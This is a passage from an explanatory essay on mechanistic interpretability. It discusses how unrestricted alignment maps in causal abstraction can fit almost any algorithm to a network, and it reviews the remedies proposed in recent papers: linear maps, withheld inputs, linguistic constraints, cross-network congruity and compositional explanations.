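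They then turned to the task with Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues had studied, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet with non-linear maps the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. The untrained models can't do the task, which violates the fifth assumption, so the ability must come from the map.

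The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, but the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

Reversible networks learned the maps well for all but one of the algorithms. The exception was the algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their map. Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured by how hard the maps are to find, but their claim that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them is true only of this algorithm.

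### Several explanations at once

Some ambiguity remains even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found four kinds of ambiguity in small networks. Several circuits (parts of a network that can do a task without the rest) reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed every interchange intervention, and one algorithm could match several different subspaces of the activations equally well.

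One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit turns on when either of its two inputs is on. One could label it "at least one" or "exactly one". The labels differ only when both inputs are on, so if that never happens, both fit.

*A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a simple model with two inputs, only the first of which affects the output. If the two inputs are always equal in the cases considered, a simpler model that treats the second as the cause passes the tests of causal abstraction. In subject-verb agreement, a researcher who tested only "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets" could similarly conclude that "cabinet" controls the verb.

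One commenter suggested adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replied that the predictions would then be correct, but the stated cause would still be wrong. For agreement, the fix is to include phrases in which the two nouns differ. This is harder when nobody knows which input features happen to occur together.

### Why linear maps?

The most common reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. In the toy network, this is enough to exclude the perverse algorithm. Take the same base and source as before and swap along any direction [u₁, u₂] of length one. The sum of the two entries becomes

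−2 + 2(u₁² − u₂²)

which is never above 0, because u₁² can't exceed 1. So the network always chooses "is", where the algorithm predicts "are". A linear map can't determine whether two nouns have the same number and then write in a convenient answer.

A network's next step usually starts with weighted sums, so it can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. This is a reason to believe that networks represent things linearly, whereas excluding bad explanations is not. Geiger and colleagues consider this a decent heuristic and list studies that found linear representations of arithmetic, sentiment, facts and syntax. As they point out, all these studies assumed that a linear map would reveal any structure that was there, so the studies provide little independent support for that assumption.

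The "onion" representations of some small recurrent networks are a counterexample to linear representation, because a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. Researchers have also found days of the week arranged on a circle in language models, although one can still swap the whole plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation.

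Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear view because of their results, but say they can't justify it formally. In some of their runs, even the linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. The dilemma in their title is that linear maps will miss variables if networks sometimes represent them non-linearly, but a good fit is no longer evidence once the maps are unrestricted. Researchers who use probes faced the same question about how complex a probe should be, and never fully settled it despite control tasks and other remedies.

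### Inputs held back

Another reply is to require the map to work on inputs it wasn't trained on. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the learned map scored almost perfectly on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. A useful test therefore withholds the items that a map could memorise, as McCoy and colleagues did when they withheld particular pairs of fillers and roles.

The theorem covers all possible inputs at once, so some map for the perverse algorithm would pass every such test. The tests are still a practical safeguard, because a researcher who learns a map from limited data is unlikely to find that map.

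Geiger and colleagues' reply centres on generalisation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for which some map exists, because the map gives the researcher complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every such claim is explanatory. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations or after more training, and an arbitrary map is little help with that.

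Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell them apart. A child who can tell the arrows apart but still fails didn't have the general ability. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might get the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

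The appeal to prediction is convincing, but control through an arbitrary map is less valuable than Geiger and colleagues suggest. In the toy example, the map produced "are" by sending [3, 1] to a vector chosen to give that answer. Anyone who knew that the answer should be "are" could have written [0, 3] into the network directly, without mentioning an algorithm.

### Help from linguistics

Linguists already have detailed hypotheses about which variables matter and how they interact. Salhan and Voudouris (2025), in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using these hypotheses to limit alignment maps. They would allow only subspaces consistent with known linguistic rules, test whether each is necessary and sufficient, and measure how localised it is.

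One of their examples comes from Turkish, in which an n before g is pronounced ŋ, as in English "finger". The underlying form sen+ge becomes "seŋge", while sen+de stays "sende". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off should produce "senge", and switching it on in the wrong place should produce "seŋde". The rule produces neither form, so a model that produces them when the feature is switched off or on isn't merely repeating correct Turkish.

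The theorem limits how much this helps. If a network can output "senge" at all, an unrestricted map can make it do so whenever the test requires it. The linguistic rule specifies what should happen but not what kind of map is allowed. It is more useful for identifying which cases belong together. If one feature controls the change from n to ŋ, a map fitted on some words should work on others with the same sounds, so the researcher has a principled way to choose which words to withhold from fitting. But the network may use a solution that no linguist has described, and a map restricted to known rules would miss it.

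### Comparing families of networks

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without naming an algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a network's vectors resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. Vectors count as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. The score, called congruity, is 0 if a network's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, so a high score means the two networks can't be told apart.

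They first tested this on transformers they had programmed by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four methods sorted the numbers and two counted them, and each method had 100 variants. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

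The method uses no labels, so it removes the freedom to choose them. But researchers must still decide which components don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues showed that several circuits can explain the same behaviour. Sun and Toneva also measure similarity with linear maps. They acknowledge that if every alignment map were allowed, almost any network would count as implementing any interpretation, and the comparison would mean little.

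### Explaining each part

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They consider an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, in addition to its outputs matching the network's outputs.

That requirement doesn't exclude the maps in the theorem. The proof ensures that the steps already match, in the sense that one can read the correct value of every variable from its assigned place, even after earlier swaps. For example, the perverse algorithm's "same number" variable has the correct value for all four phrases.

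In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) build on this account and require more of an explanation. They divide a network into parts and the connections between them. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen margin of error. Among the explanations that meet this requirement, they prefer the one with the shortest total description, including the length needed to relate the parts to concepts people understand.

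This counts the map as part of the description. The statement "It checks whether the nouns match" isn't enough to reconstruct how the toy network computes its sum. One would also need the table that assigns each phrase its number and each mixed pair its destination. With four phrases, that table is already longer than the rule "add the two numbers", and it grows with every new noun.

But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that how much effort it takes to relate parts to human concepts is subjective. They connect short descriptions with understandable ones by conjecturing that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, which is called "explanatory optimism". They also allow parts that cut across a network's layers, which gives researchers more freedom in choosing a description. They propose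 a way to search for explanations but haven't yet shown that it leads to one answer for a language model.

### What an intermediate level fixes

Using an automaton or a role scheme as the intermediate level does not by itself make a description harder to impose, because the theorem applies to any algorithm whose variables fit into the network. Adding states and transitions adds predictions, but an unrestricted map can satisfy all of them.

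A good fit is stronger evidence for a description that makes more predictions per free choice. In the toy example, the unrestricted map allowed a free choice of destination for each of twelve mixed pairs. A single direction in a space of two numbers allows only one choice, its angle, which has to work for all 16 swaps.

An intermediate level written in vectors can make many predictions from few choices. A weighted automaton uses the same matrix for "the" wherever the word occurs, and a single change of axes must align the automaton with the network after every word. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues' formula uses one matrix W and one vector per word for all sentences. If a researcher instead learns a separate map for every word position, each new prediction requires a new choice, and calling the result an automaton adds little. Boguraev and colleagues did learn separate directions for every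 layer and position, but their strongest evidence came from applying those directions, without further adjustment, to constructions left out of training.

An intermediate level gives researchers less freedom to impose a description if the same map has to work for many words, positions and sentences. Otherwise, it mostly shifts that freedom from choosing the labels to choosing the map. Either way, researchers keep some freedom because they still choose the roles or decide how finely to divide the states.

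Some of the remaining descriptions can all be true of one network, because they differ only in detail, like the two machines for "the keys to the cabinet", or only in their axes. Others conflict, such as the claims that a network computes parity by switching between two states and that it does so by counting all the 1s. With a fixed map, a swap can rule out at least one of those claims.
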